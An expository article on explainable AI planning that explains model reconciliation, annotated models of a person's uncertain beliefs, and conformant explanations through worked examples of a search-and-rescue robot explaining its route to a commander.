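# Explaining and acting understandably when the human's model is uncertain or there are several observers

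## Explaining a plan to one person whose beliefs are known

In automated planning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a program takes a description of the world, a goal and a list of actions a machine can perform, and searches for a sequence of those actions that reaches the goal. Some of these programs control robots, and others advise people who make the final decision. In both cases, a person who looks at the plan may want to know why the program chose it over another.

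Older research answered that question entirely from the program's own description of the task. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, called this a soliloquy. Such an explanation may satisfy an engineer who knows how the system works, but most people understand the task differently, so a plan that makes sense under the program's description can look foolish to them. The paper therefore treats an explanation as a correction to the person's understanding of the task.

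### Planning problems and optimal plans

In a classical planning problem, the world changes only when the agent acts, and each action has a definite result. In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) write such a problem as a model M = ⟨F, A, I, G, C⟩. F is a finite set of facts, such as "the robot is in the hall". A state is the set of facts true at a given moment, and all other facts in F are false. I is the initial state, G is the set of facts that must be true at the end, A is the set of available actions, and C gives each action a positive cost.

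Three sets of facts describe an action a. Its preconditions, pre(a), must be true before the agent can perform it. Its add effects, adds(a), become true afterwards, and its delete effects, dels(a), become false. The agent can therefore perform a in state s if pre(a) ⊆ s, and the next state is

s′ = (s \ dels(a)) ∪ adds(a).

For example, an action might move a robot from a hall into a north room. Its preconditions are that the robot is in the hall and that the passage between the two is clear. The action adds "the robot is in the north room" and deletes "the robot is in the hall".

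A plan π is a sequence of actions. It is valid in M if the agent can perform each action in turn, starting from I, and ends in a state that contains G. The cost C(π, M) is the sum of the costs of its actions, or infinity if π is not valid in M. C*(M) is the lowest cost of any valid plan in M, and π is optimal in M when C(π, M) = C*(M). Both C and C* take the model as an argument because the same sequence of actions can have a low cost in one model and be impossible in another.

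### The robot's model and the mental model

Let Mᵣ be the model the robot plans with, and let Mₕ, the mental model, represent what the person believes about the robot's task, including its starting state, goal, actions and costs. Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2021) point out in *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation* that Mₕ is the robot's own approximation of the person's beliefs, written in the same format as Mᵣ so that a program can compare the two. Mᵣ can also be mistaken, but the robot can only explain its plan by what it takes to be true.

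The running example is a robot that scouts a damaged building and reports to a commander outside. Both start with the building's blueprint, but rubble has since blocked some corridors and fallen walls have opened others. Only the robot is inside to see these changes.

The same problem arises in a smaller building, where the robot must get from a hall to a target room and each move counts as 1. The northern and middle routes each pass through one room and take two moves. The southern route takes three.

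| Passage | Robot's model | Mental model |
|---|---|---|
| Hall to north room | clear | clear |
| North room to target | blocked | clear |
| Hall to middle room | clear | blocked |
| Middle room to target | blocked | clear |
| Southern route, all three moves | clear | clear |

The robot goes south because no other route gets there, so its plan is optimal in its own model, with C(π, Mᵣ) = C*(Mᵣ) = 3. The commander thinks the northern route is open, so in her model C*(Mₕ) = 2 and the robot appears to have wasted a move. Her reasoning is sound, because the robot's plan is worse given the blueprint.

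### Model reconciliation and the shortest explanation

Model reconciliation means explaining a plan by updating the mental model until the plan is optimal in it. An update is a single correction: it adds one statement to Mₕ or removes one. The statement may concern the initial state, the goal, or an action's precondition, effect or cost. A set of updates E explains the plan π when

C(π, Mᵣ) = C*(Mᵣ) and C(π, Mₕ + E) = C*(Mₕ + E).

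Every update has to agree with the robot's model. Chakraborti and colleagues note that without this restriction, a planner could produce explanations that contradict the robot's own model, which would amount to lying.

Explanations aim for optimality, even though the person might be content to learn that the plan works, because of the alternatives she has in mind. Researchers call the plan that a person expected or proposes instead a foil. If the commander asks "why not go north?", the robot only has to show that its plan is valid and has a lower cost than that one foil. If she asks "why this plan?", any plan she can think of is a potential foil, and making π optimal in the updated model addresses them all at once.

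The definition makes the strong assumption that the person can find optimal plans as well as the program can. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest relaxing it by accepting a plan whose cost is within some margin of the optimum. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) goes further and questions whether explanations need optimal plans at all. It covers systems that mix discrete steps with continuous change. Optimal planning is undecidable for these systems, so plans cannot in general be tested for optimality.

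The simplest way to satisfy the definition is to list every difference between the two models. In the small building, that takes three updates, two of which the commander doesn't need. Another simple method is to report only the differences that concern the actions in the plan. Here that report would be empty, because the two models are the same for the southern route and the commander's error is about a corridor the robot never enters. Chakraborti and colleagues look for the minimally complete explanation, which is the shortest set of updates that makes the plan optimal in the mental model. The commander needs only one update, that rubble blocks the way from the north room to the target.

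Some evidence suggests that people explain in this way too. Sreedharan and colleagues gave volunteers a true map, a plan and a teammate's faulty map, and asked them to convince the teammate by marking corrections. The twelve volunteers who could mark as much as they liked mostly reported every difference. Ten others were told to use as little information as possible, and most of their explanations were minimally complete. The groups were small, and the researchers had primed everyone to correct maps, so the study is better evidence that people prefer short explanations when pressed to be brief than that they would point out model differences unprompted.

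### The search through model space

To find a minimally complete explanation, the program searches through models much as an ordinary planner searches through states. It starts at Mₕ, and each step applies one update that brings the model one correction closer to Mᵣ. At each model, the program checks whether π is optimal, which requires solving a planning problem. It examines models with fewer updates first (Chakraborti and colleagues use A*, a standard best-first search), so the first model in which π is optimal gives the shortest explanation.

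In the small building, the search starts with the blueprint, finds the two-move northern plan and rejects the model. It can then try three single updates. Opening the passage from the hall to the middle room only adds a second two-move route. If the passage from the middle room to the target is blocked, the northern plan still works. Blocking the passage from the north room to the target removes the northern plan. The shortest remaining plan then has three moves, so the search stops.

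If the robot's model and the person's model have k differences, the search must consider 2ᵏ models in the worst case. In the 2017 experiments, the researchers made the person's model by randomly deleting preconditions and effects from the robot's. On four block-stacking problems, the search took between 2.2 and 18.5 seconds with three differences, and between 48 and 6,850 seconds (almost two hours) with ten. Starting with the updates relevant to the robot's plan or the currently expected plan saved between 29 and 66 per cent of the time on a similar set of block-stacking problems, but very little in two other domains.

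The explanations were often short. With ten differences between the models, they needed only two or three updates in block-stacking and one or two in a planetary-rover domain. In a logistics domain, however, five differences still needed four or five updates. A minimal explanation can leave out more when fewer of the person's errors affect the plan, but random deletions are a poor guide to the errors that real people make.

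Later work confirmed that the problem is inherently hard. Sreedharan, Bercher and Kambhampati (2022), in *On the Computational Complexity of Model Reconciliations*, proved that a standard yes-or-no version is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, putting it in a class that most computer scientists believe is harder than NP. A solver must decide whether there is a set of updates under which every rival plan costs at least as much as the one being explained, which gives a sense of why the problem is hard. *On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation* (2020) handles the search by translating the planning problem into propositional logic and using a logic solver for the checks. Sreedharan and Bercher (2026), in *Compiling Model Reconciliation Explanation Problems into Stackelberg and FOND Planning Problems*, still describe most methods as blind breadth-first search with rudimentary guidance at best. One of their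 proposals recasts the task as a game in which a leader picks the explanation and a follower checks whether it holds, so that existing planners for such games can solve it.

### How a true fact can undo an explanation

Suppose the robot has told the commander about the rubble in the north, and she accepts the southern route. Later she hears from someone else that the wall between the hall and the middle room has come down. This information is true, but it makes the robot's three-move plan look wrong to her again, because she still mistakenly believes that the middle room leads to the target and so sees a two-move route through it.

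This happens because a minimally complete explanation leaves some of the person's errors in place as long as they do no harm. Two errors can cancel out, as the commander's errors about the two ends of the middle route did until only one was corrected. The researchers call minimally complete explanations non-monotonic, meaning that adding true information can make them fail.

The 2017 paper illustrates the same effect with errors about actions. Fetch, a mobile robot with one arm, must tuck in the arm and lower its torso before it drives. Tucking the arm lowers the torso automatically. A user who knows none of this thinks the tuck is unnecessary until she learns that driving requires a tucked arm. If she then learns that driving also requires a lowered torso, she expects a separate crouching action and thinks the plan can't work without it, because she doesn't know that tucking the arm also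 lowers the torso.

A minimally monotonic explanation is the shortest one that no further true update can undo. In the small building, it has two updates, the rubble in the north and the rubble beyond the middle room. Learning about the fallen wall afterwards doesn't undo it. For Fetch, it also has two updates, that tucking lowers the torso and that driving requires a lowered torso. Neither is the update about the tucked arm, which justified the plan on its own. A designer therefore can't always build a minimally monotonic explanation by adding updates to the shortest one that justifies the plan.

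A durable explanation needed no more updates than the minimally complete one in the rover and logistics tests, and one to three more in block-stacking. Computing time rose much more sharply in two of the domains. The rover problems took between 2,018 and 3,801 seconds, compared with 13 to 105 for the minimally complete explanation. The shorter explanation will usually do for one conversation about one plan. If the person will keep learning about the building from other sources, the durable one is probably worth the wait.

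### Acting so that the plan needs no explanation

The robot can also change its own behaviour and leave the person's beliefs as they are. Three kinds of behaviour are relevant here, and researchers used their names loosely until *Explicability?* (Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018) distinguished them.

Behaviour is explicable when it fits what an observer who knows the goal expects. *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (2015) gives an early version, which labels each action with the tasks a person would associate with it and scores from 0 to 1 how much sense the labelled plan makes. Chakraborti and colleagues object that someone may be able to say what an action is for without having expected it. The 2024 book instead scores the plan π by its distance from the nearest plan that the observer expects on the basis of Mₕ, with a smaller distance giving a higher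 score. The distance can be a difference in cost or in the actions used.

Legible behaviour reveals the robot's goal to an observer who is unsure which of several goals it is pursuing. The legibility score rises as fewer goals remain consistent with the robot's actions. Goal obfuscation does the reverse, keeping the goal hidden. Predictable behaviour lets an observer who knows the goal foresee the robot's next steps. After the robot has carried out the first part of a plan, the predictability score is inversely proportional to the number of ways the observer believes the plan could continue.

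Behaviour can have one of these properties without another. If two corridors are equally short, the robot is explicable whichever it takes, but the observer can't tell in advance which it will be. If a robot that cannot reverse sets off on an odd detour to keep its outstretched arm clear of a wall, only one route may remain. Its behaviour is then predictable from that point on, although nobody would have expected the detour. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) reports experiments showing that legibility and predictability can also conflict. People who know that an arm is reaching for the right-hand one of two objects expect it to move straight there, but swinging out to the right first reveals the target sooner, by a less efficient path.

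The drawback of explicable behaviour is that the plan the person expects may have a high cost or be impossible. In the small building, the commander expects the robot to go north, but rubble blocks the way, so the robot can only explain its route. If it could clear the rubble at a cost of 4, it could go north as expected for a total cost of 6, twice that of the southern route. Whether that would be better than a one-line explanation depends on how disruptive it is to interrupt the commander.

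### One uncertain model, or several known ones

Almost all the work described so far assumes Mₕ is known. Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that a robot has no direct access to this mental model and would have to learn it, but they assumed it was known so that they could study explanation by itself. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) calls the assumption unrealistic for robots that help people in daily life, because users can't reasonably be expected to write out everything they believe about the robot.

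The assumption that the robot knows the person's beliefs can fail in two ways, which are easy to confuse because both leave the robot with a set of models instead of one. Suppose the robot doesn't know whether the commander has heard about the rubble in the north. Exactly one of the two possible mental models is hers. The robot can represent its uncertainty in an annotated model, which marks certain conditions as only possibly present, and it can also ask her. Her answer rules out one of the models and may show that she needs no explanation.

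Suppose instead that there are two rescuers, only one of whom has heard about the rubble, and the robot knows which one. Asking questions would not rule out either model, because each is held by one of the rescuers. Sreedharan and colleagues show in their 2021 article that a conformant explanation, which works in every model of the set, covers both this situation and that of a single commander whose model is uncertain. With two rescuers, the robot can also speak to each separately and tell each only what that person is missing. These messages are shorter, but the rescuers may come away with different and perhaps inconsistent accounts of the same plan. According to the article, this can cause confusion and loss of trust in teams that depend on a shared picture of the task.

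## Writing down what the person might believe

The search for an explanation starts from a single mental model. If the robot doesn't know whether the commander has heard about the rubble, it has no single model to use, so the designer first has to decide how the program will represent this uncertainty. It could keep a list of complete models, one for each version of what she might believe, or one model with the uncertain parts marked. It could also use a general probability distribution, which gives the probability of every combination of beliefs and so can record that some beliefs tend to occur together.

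### Listing the models one by one

A list works well when the designer knows the few possible sources of a person's beliefs. Suppose every commander carries either the original blueprint or a map that the robot sent out that morning. The program then stores two models, perhaps with a probability for each. The models can differ in any way, including in what the commander thinks an action costs.

*Maintaining Evolving Domain Models* (Bryce, Benton and Boldt, 2016) describes Marshal, a system that tracks how a user's mental model changes. Marshal keeps a set of candidate models and weights each one by how well it fits the evidence, such as the user's answers to questions and the plans the user has labelled valid or invalid. On the International Space Station, for example, one task closes the valves of a nitrogen tank and another needs the nitrogen. Flight controllers could see that the two tasks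 must not overlap, but the planning tool had no such rule. When a plan fails for this reason, Marshal can propose the missing precondition for the user to confirm. Marshal treats the user as the expert and corrects the program's model, but a robot that explains its plans could use the same kind of weighted set to represent its uncertainty about what a person believes.

A list of possible models becomes unwieldy when there are many separate doubts, because each one doubles the number of models. *Handling Model Uncertainty and Multiplicity in Explanations via Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2018) compared computing a separate explanation for each model with running a single search on a compact description of the whole set. Both took about 11 seconds with two models, but with sixteen, the separate explanations took 936 seconds and the single search took 292.

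### Annotated models

The compact description is an annotated model. Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do (2013), in *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models*, developed this kind of annotation to represent doubts about the world. In their example, a robot's gripper may have a fault that prevents it from lifting heavy balls. The person writing the model doesn't know whether it does, so she lists "the ball is light" as a possible precondition of picking up the ball. The gripper may also need cleaning, so she lists "the ball is dirty" as a possible effect. Sreedharan and colleagues apply the notation to explanation, where the doubt is about what the commander believes. The "true" model is then the commander's, even if she is wrong about the building.

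An annotated model has the form 𝕄 = ⟨F, 𝔸, 𝕀, 𝔾, C⟩. F is the set of facts and C gives the action costs, as in an ordinary model. The actions 𝔸, the initial state 𝕀 and the goal 𝔾 each have a known part and a possible part.

| Part of the mental model | Known | Possible |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditions of action a | pre(a) | p̃re(a) |
| Add effects of a | adds(a) | ãdds(a) |
| Delete effects of a | dels(a) | d̃els(a) |
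| Initial facts | I⁰ | I⁺ |
| Goal facts | G⁰ | G⁺ |

The program produces an ordinary model by including or leaving out each possible condition. It adds a subset of each possible set to the corresponding known set, so the initial state, for example, becomes I⁰ ∪ χ for some χ ⊆ I⁺. The completion set contains all the ordinary models that the program can produce this way. Each choice is independent, so k possible conditions give 2ᵏ models, and ten annotations give 1,024 possible models of the commander.

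The notation can't mark an action's cost as merely possible. If the robot doesn't know whether the commander thinks clearing rubble costs 1 or 4, the designer has to list the alternatives or extend the notation.

Each possible condition f also has a probability p(f) of being in the person's mental model. Write Sₚ for the set of all possible conditions and S(M) for the ones that a particular model M includes. The likelihood of M is then

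L(M) = ∏ p(f) over all f in S(M) × ∏ (1 − p(f)) over all f in Sₚ \ S(M).

The program computes the likelihood of M by multiplying the probability of each condition that M includes and the probability of absence for each condition that M leaves out. The likelihoods add up to 1 over the whole completion set.

Good values for p(f) are hard to get. The 2018 paper treats p(f) as the confidence with which a program has learned the condition from observations. But Sreedharan and colleagues warn in their book that observing the commander at work isn't enough, because her behaviour shows how she understands her own task and may reveal little about what she thinks the robot can do. *Robust planning with incomplete domain models* (2017) describes a planner that uses records of past successful plans to reduce the modelling work, but according to the 2018 paper, it is unrealistic to expect a large supply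 of such records. Where the modeller gives no figure, Nguyen and colleagues use ½. The 2018 experiments treated all possible conditions as equally likely, so they don't test how well anyone can estimate these probabilities.

### Sixteen possible commanders

In the running search-and-rescue example from Sreedharan and colleagues, a robot at P1 has to collect data at P5. It knows that the commander understands the goal and that any disagreement must concern four things. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

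| What the commander may believe | Kind of condition | p(f) |
|---|---|---|
| The path from P1 to P9 is clear | initial fact | 0.7 |
| The path from P4 to P5 is clear | initial fact | 0.4 |
| The robot can use its hands | initial fact | 0.8 |
| Clearing a passage requires usable hands | precondition | 0.9 |

Four doubtful points give 2⁴ = 16 models. In one of them, the commander believes that the first path is clear and the second is blocked, that the robot can use its hands, and that it needs them to clear a passage. The likelihood of this model is

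0.7 × (1 − 0.4) × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.3024.

A robot that assumed the most likely model in the set was correct would still be wrong about 70 per cent of the time. The model that differs from the most likely one on all four points has a likelihood of 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.0024.

The robot has to consider whole models because the beliefs interact. For example, if the commander learns that the robot can't use its hands but thinks that clearing rubble doesn't require hands, she will still expect it to clear a blocked passage.

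The published definition gives probabilities to possible preconditions and effects but not to possible initial facts, although three of the four doubts in this case concern initial facts. A simple fix is to treat the initial state as the effects of an imaginary first action and the goal as the preconditions of an imaginary last one. Bryce and colleagues define both this way, and the explanation printed in the 2018 paper also labels initial facts as effects. The same explanation tags the robot's use of its hands as a known condition, which would leave three doubts and eight models. The tag may be a slip, because the text clearly counts sixteen models.

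### Beliefs that come together

The likelihood formula multiplies probabilities, which is correct only if the beliefs are independent, meaning that learning the commander holds one of them gives the robot no information about the others. Nguyen and colleagues state this assumption explicitly. They considered Bayesian networks and similar models that can represent links between conditions, but decided these would require too much extra information from the person writing the model.

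The assumption is fairly harmless for a gripper that may be weak and may be dirty, but it is more doubtful for people, who get many of their beliefs at once from a map, a manual or a training course.

The small building shows what can go wrong. Suppose the commander already knows about the rubble in the north and is equally likely to have the old blueprint or the robot's current map. The maps disagree about which of the two passages on the middle route is blocked, but both show one blocked, so she will accept the southern plan whichever map she has.

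An annotated model would mark each of the two passages as possibly clear, with a probability of ½, which gives four models with a likelihood of 0.25 each. In one of them both passages are clear, so the commander sees a two-move route through the middle and objects to the robot's three-move plan. The program therefore assigns this objection a probability of 0.25, when the true probability is zero. If the program must find an explanation that works in all four models, that explanation will have to correct a mistaken belief that nobody holds.

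The error grows with the number of linked beliefs. Suppose one commander in five still uses last year's map, which is wrong about four corridors, and the rest have a map that is right about all four. The annotated model can correctly record a 0.2 probability that a commander is wrong about each corridor, but its probabilities for combinations of these beliefs will still be badly wrong.

| Corridors the commander has wrong | True probability | Product formula |
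|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.4096 |
| One | 0 | 0.4096 |
| Two | 0 | 0.1536 |
| Three | 0 | 0.0256 |
| All four | 0.2 | 0.0016 |

The formula puts 59 per cent of the probability on nonexistent commanders with one, two or three errors, and it makes commanders with the old map 125 times too rare. A robot that relied on these numbers would see a need for corrections far too often and would be least prepared for the commander who needs the most help. With ten corridors instead of four, the formula would put the chance of meeting a commander with the old map at about one in ten million. A list with two entries, weighted 0.8 and 0.2, represents this case better.

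Annotated models can represent one common kind of link between doubts. Planning models usually describe an action once, as a template such as "clear the passage between x and y", and Nguyen and colleagues attach their annotations to the template. A commander who thinks clearing requires hands is therefore modeled as thinking so for every passage. If the designer annotated six passages separately, this one doubt would produce 64 combinations of beliefs, most of them implausible. Templates don't help with the corridors on an old map, because those are separate initial facts.

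### Giving weights to linked beliefs

When there are too many doubts to list but some of them are clearly linked, the designer can write the links down. Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues (2024), in *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios*, represent the mental model as a set of logical statements φᵢ, each with a weight wᵢ. Let ω be one complete way of making the basic facts true or false. Its probability is

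P(ω) = (1/Z) exp(Σ wᵢ · 1[φᵢ is true in ω]),

where Z is the number that makes all the probabilities add up to 1. A combination becomes more probable as it satisfies more of the statements, especially those with high weights.

If every statement concerns a single fact, this formula reduces to the product used for annotated models, with p(f) = eʷ/(1 + eʷ). A probability of 0.8 then corresponds to a weight of about 1.39. The two differ when a statement mentions several facts. For the middle route, the designer can write "one of the two passages is clear and the other is blocked" and give it a weight of 3. The two combinations that satisfy this statement each get e³ ≈ 20.1 before division by Z, and the other two each get 1. The probability that the commander thinks both passages are clear falls from 0.25 to 1/42.2, or about 0.024, while the probability that the commander thinks any given passage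 is clear stays at ½.

The weights are hard to choose because each one can affect the probabilities of other statements. A statement a with weight 1 has a probability of 0.73 by itself. In one of the paper's examples, the designer also includes "if a, then b" with weight 2, and the probability of a drops to 0.61, although the second statement isn't evidence against a. In the experiments, Vasileiou and colleagues assigned the weights at random and made the person's model by randomly removing material from the program's, so the results don't show how to set the weights for real people. They do show that the method can handle planning problems of some size. Within a limit of 500 seconds, it solved 24 to 28 of the 37 or 38 problems in each test, two or three more than a version that ignored the weights.

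The paper also gives two reasons for using probabilities: the robot may be unsure what the commander believes, and the commander may be unsure herself. A designer should keep these apart, because a value of 0.7 could mean that seven commanders in ten are convinced the path is clear, or that this commander thinks it probably is. An annotated model can express only the robot's uncertainty, because in every model of the completion set the person is certain of everything.

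### Unknown actions and nearly empty models

The commander may never have heard of one of the robot's actions. The 2018 paper handles this by including the action in her model with no preconditions or effects, so she sees the robot perform a pointless step. In their 2021 article, Sreedharan and colleagues instead suggest including a dummy copy of the action with preconditions that can never be true. She then sees a plan that can't work, which seems closer to the situation of someone who doesn't know the robot has that ability.

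An impossible precondition is also useful when the person expects an action that the robot doesn't have. The precondition then belongs to the robot's model, and the robot adds it to the person's model to explain that it can't do the action. If the robot isn't sure whether the person knows about one of its actions, the designer can mark the impossible precondition as possibly present in the person's model. These methods work only if the program has a name for the action.

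A nearly empty mental model can mean either that the commander knows nothing about the task or that the robot knows nothing about what the commander believes. In the first case, both the known and the possible sets are empty, which leaves one model, in which no action has any conditions. Marshal starts from such a model and revises it as evidence arrives. In the second case, the known sets are empty and the possible sets contain everything. Any fact could be a precondition, an add effect or a delete effect of any action, and could also be part of the initial state or the goal. With only five actions and ten facts, that makes 3 × 5 × 10 + 2 × 10 = 170 possible conditions, and about 1.5 × 10⁵¹ models.

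This covers doubts that the designer would have forgotten to mark, as long as the list of facts and actions is complete. *Domain Concretization from Examples* (2020), which deals with gaps in a robot's own knowledge, distinguishes known unknowns from unknown unknowns in this way. But if every condition has a probability of ½, the program treats absurd models as just as likely as sensible ones. Marshal partly avoids this by favouring changes that fit the usual patterns of actions. For example, a precondition is often also a delete effect, because a robot that leaves a room must be in it beforehand and is not in it afterwards. When Marshal revises a model to allow for drift, it gives a change that fits such a rule fifty times the weight of one that breaks it. For a teammate about whom the robot knows almost nothing, Sreedharan and colleagues recommend learning a narrower annotated model from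 data collected from that person before explaining anything.

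## Finding one explanation that works for every possible model

Suppose the robot has an annotated model of the commander but can't question her, perhaps because she is busy directing other teams. It needs an explanation that she will accept whichever of the possible models is hers. Sending her the minimally complete explanations for all the models together can fail, even when each explanation works for its own model.

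### Why separate explanations do not add up

The problem can arise when the small building has two locked doors, one between the hall and the middle room and one at the start of the southern route. The robot carries a keycard that opens both. Rubble still blocks the way to the target from the north and middle rooms, so the robot takes the southern route, which is three moves long.

The commander knows about the rubble in the north and the lock on the middle door, but she doesn't know about the keycard. The robot is unsure whether she thinks the southern door is locked and whether she thinks the passage from the middle room to the target is clear. It therefore has four possible models of her beliefs, and two of them are enough to cause problems.

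Commander A thinks the southern door is unlocked and the passage beyond the middle room is clear. She believes the robot can't open the middle door, so she expects it to go south and needs no explanation. Commander B knows the southern door is locked and there is rubble beyond the middle room. She sees no way for the robot to reach the target, and she needs to be told only that the robot has a keycard.

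Sending both explanations therefore means sending only the keycard update. This satisfies commander B, but commander A now thinks the robot can open the middle door and reach the target in two moves, so the southern plan, which she would have accepted without comment, looks wrong to her.

To satisfy both commanders, the robot has to send two updates, that it has a keycard and that rubble blocks the way from the middle room to the target. Neither commander's separate explanation includes the rubble, because commander B already knows about it and it only matters to commander A once she has heard about the keycard. The robot could not have found this pair by combining the separate explanations.

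### Conformant explanations

In 2018, Sreedharan and colleagues gave the name "conformant explanation" to a single explanation that works in every model of the completion set. They define it through robustness, which is the total likelihood of the models in which the explanation works:

R(E) = Σ L(M), over all models M in the completion set with C(π, M + E) = C*(M + E).

A conformant explanation has a robustness, R(E), of 1. If every possible condition has a probability strictly between 0 and 1, every model has a nonzero probability, so a robustness of 1 requires the explanation to work in all of them. The exact probabilities then make no difference, so a mistake that one commander in a thousand makes matters as much as one that nearly all of them make.

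A conformant explanation always exists, because the robot can correct every error it knows the commander has and tell her the truth about every doubtful condition. Every possible model then becomes the robot's own model, in which the plan is optimal. The hard part is finding the shortest such explanation.

The guarantee covers only the models in the set, so the explanation may fail if the commander holds a belief that the designer never marked as possible.

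### Two models that stand for the whole set

Checking the definition directly would mean solving a planning problem in each of the 2ᵏ models for every candidate explanation. Sreedharan and colleagues check only two models. The program builds the most relaxed model, Mₘₐₓ, by resolving every uncertainty in the way that makes the goal easier to reach, and the least relaxed model, Mₘᵢₙ, by resolving each one the opposite way.

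| Part of the model | Most relaxed, Mₘₐₓ | Least relaxed, Mₘᵢₙ |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditions of a | pre(a) | pre(a) ∪ p̃re(a) |
| Add effects of a | adds(a) ∪ ãdds(a) | adds(a) |
| Delete effects of a | dels(a) | dels(a) ∪ d̃els(a) |
| Initial state | I⁰ ∪ I⁺ | I⁰ |
| Goal | G⁰ | G⁰ ∪ G⁺ |

In the building with the locked doors, Mₘₐₓ has an unlocked southern door and a clear passage beyond the middle room, while Mₘᵢₙ has a locked southern door and a blocked passage.

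The plan π is optimal in every possible model if it is optimal in Mₘₐₓ and executable in Mₘᵢₙ. A plan is executable, or "valid", if the robot can perform each action in turn and reach the goal. The program has to solve a planning problem to check that π is optimal in Mₘₐₓ, but it only has to step through the plan once to check that π is executable in Mₘᵢₙ.

### Why the test works

The 2018 paper justifies the test only briefly. The full proof uses the fact that a plan that works in one model also works in any more relaxed model.

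Take two models M and M′ with the same facts, actions and costs, where M′ is at least as relaxed as M. This means that I ⊆ I′ and G′ ⊆ G, and that for every action a,

pre′(a) ⊆ pre(a), adds(a) ⊆ adds′(a) and dels′(a) ⊆ dels(a).

Now run the same plan in both models. Let s be the state reached in M at some point, and s′ the state reached in M′. At the start, s ⊆ s′ because I ⊆ I′. If s ⊆ s′ holds before an action a that the agent can perform in M, then pre′(a) ⊆ pre(a) ⊆ s ⊆ s′, so the agent can also perform a in M′. The action adds at least as much in M′ and deletes no more, so

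(s \ dels(a)) ∪ adds(a) ⊆ (s′ \ dels′(a)) ∪ adds′(a).

The state in M is therefore still a subset of the state in M′ after the action, and applying the same argument to each action shows that this holds after the whole plan. At the end, G′ ⊆ G ⊆ s ⊆ s′, so the plan also reaches the goal in M′. Every plan that is valid in M is therefore valid in M′ at the same cost.

Let M be any model in the completion set. M is at least as relaxed as Mₘᵢₙ, so if π is valid in Mₘᵢₙ, it is valid in M. Mₘₐₓ is at least as relaxed as M, so any plan with a lower cost than π in M would also be valid and have a lower cost than π in Mₘₐₓ. No such plan exists because π is optimal in Mₘₐₓ, so π is also optimal in M.

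The test also never rejects an explanation that works. Mₘₐₓ and Mₘᵢₙ both belong to the completion set, because each either includes or omits any given possible condition. So if π is optimal in every model of the set, it is optimal in Mₘₐₓ and valid in Mₘᵢₙ.

### Where the test needs care

The last step of the proof fails if only some of the models in the completion set are real possibilities. For the commander who has either the old blueprint or the current map, Mₘₐₓ has both passages of the middle route clear, so the test rejects the southern plan, even though that plan is optimal on both maps. The resulting explanation is still correct but longer than necessary.

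Some combinations in the completion set are physically impossible. Sreedharan and colleagues mention a block-stacking model in which a block can end up in the gripper and on the table at once, and say that the reconciliation process will resolve such inconsistencies. The search does this by adding updates, which the person then has to listen to, until the impossible model no longer allows a better plan.

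A more serious problem arises when an action requires some fact to be false. The proof assumes that extra facts never block an action or a goal, which is true only if all preconditions and goals are positive. Suppose the small building has a shortcut that is open only while the alarm is off, and the robot doesn't know whether the commander thinks the alarm is on. "The alarm is on" is then a possible initial fact, so it is true in Mₘₐₓ, where it closes the shortcut. The southern plan is optimal in Mₘₐₓ and executable in Mₘᵢₙ, so it passes the test, but a commander who thinks the alarm is off will expect the robot to take the shortcut.

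The usual repair is to add "the alarm is off" as a separate fact and make it an ordinary precondition of the shortcut. Both alarm facts are then possible initial facts, and both are true in Mₘₐₓ. The shortcut is therefore open in Mₘₐₓ, and the test correctly rejects the plan. This makes the test reliable again, but the designer has to accept a model in which the alarm is both on and off.

The proof also assumes that an action costs the same in every possible model, which is always so in an annotated model.

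### Protection against later news

A minimally complete explanation can fail when the person later learns another true fact. A conformant explanation still works if that fact concerns one of the doubtful conditions, because learning it only changes the person's model to another one in the completion set, and the explanation works for every model in that set.

This gives another way to compute a durable explanation for a person whose beliefs the robot knows exactly. The program marks every difference between the two models as merely possible. The completion set then contains every model that results from correcting some, all or none of the person's errors, so the shortest conformant explanation is also the shortest one that no further true update can invalidate. The method works only if the two models agree on action costs.

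In the original small building, without the locks, marking all three of the commander's errors as possible gives an Mₘₐₓ in which the northern and middle routes are both clear. The robot then has to report the rubble on both routes to make the southern plan optimal in that model. This is the minimally monotonic explanation given earlier. Sreedharan and colleagues (2021) compute such explanations with a separate search that starts from the robot's model and works back towards the person's.

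### The search

The program finds a conformant explanation with a modified version of the search used when there is a single known model. Each point in the search is now a pair of models and the updates that led to it.

1. Build Mₘₐₓ and Mₘᵢₙ from the annotated model and start with an empty list of updates.
2. Take the pair with the fewest updates so far.
3. Check whether π is optimal in the current Mₘₐₓ and executable in the current Mₘᵢₙ. If it is, return the list of updates.
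4. Otherwise, create a new pair for each allowed update. If either model contains a condition that the robot's model lacks, remove it from both. If the robot's model contains a condition that either model lacks, add it to both.
5. Drop any pair that the search has already examined, and go back to step 2.

An update often changes only one model of the pair. If the commander may think a path is clear when it is really blocked, the path is clear in Mₘₐₓ and blocked in Mₘᵢₙ. Telling her that it is blocked changes only Mₘₐₓ. The path is then blocked in both models, so the robot is no longer uncertain about whether she thinks it is clear.

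The program has to build the two models only once, at the start. An update settles one condition for every possible commander without affecting the other uncertain conditions. Updating Mₘₐₓ therefore gives the same result as updating the whole annotated model and recomputing its most relaxed version. The same is true of Mₘᵢₙ, so the program never has to write out the 2ᵏ models.

In the building with the locked doors, there are three allowed updates. The search examines the following cases, among others.

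| Updates | Southern plan optimal in Mₘₐₓ? | Southern plan executable in Mₘᵢₙ? |
|---|---|---|
| None | yes | no, the southern door is locked |
| The robot has a keycard | no, the middle route takes two moves | yes |
| Rubble blocks the passage beyond the middle room | yes | no, the southern door is locked |
| The southern door is locked | no, no route is open | no, the southern door is locked |
| The robot has a keycard, and rubble blocks the passage beyond the middle room | yes | yes |

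The keycard makes the plan possible for commanders who know about the southern lock, and the rubble rules out the shorter route that the keycard would otherwise open.

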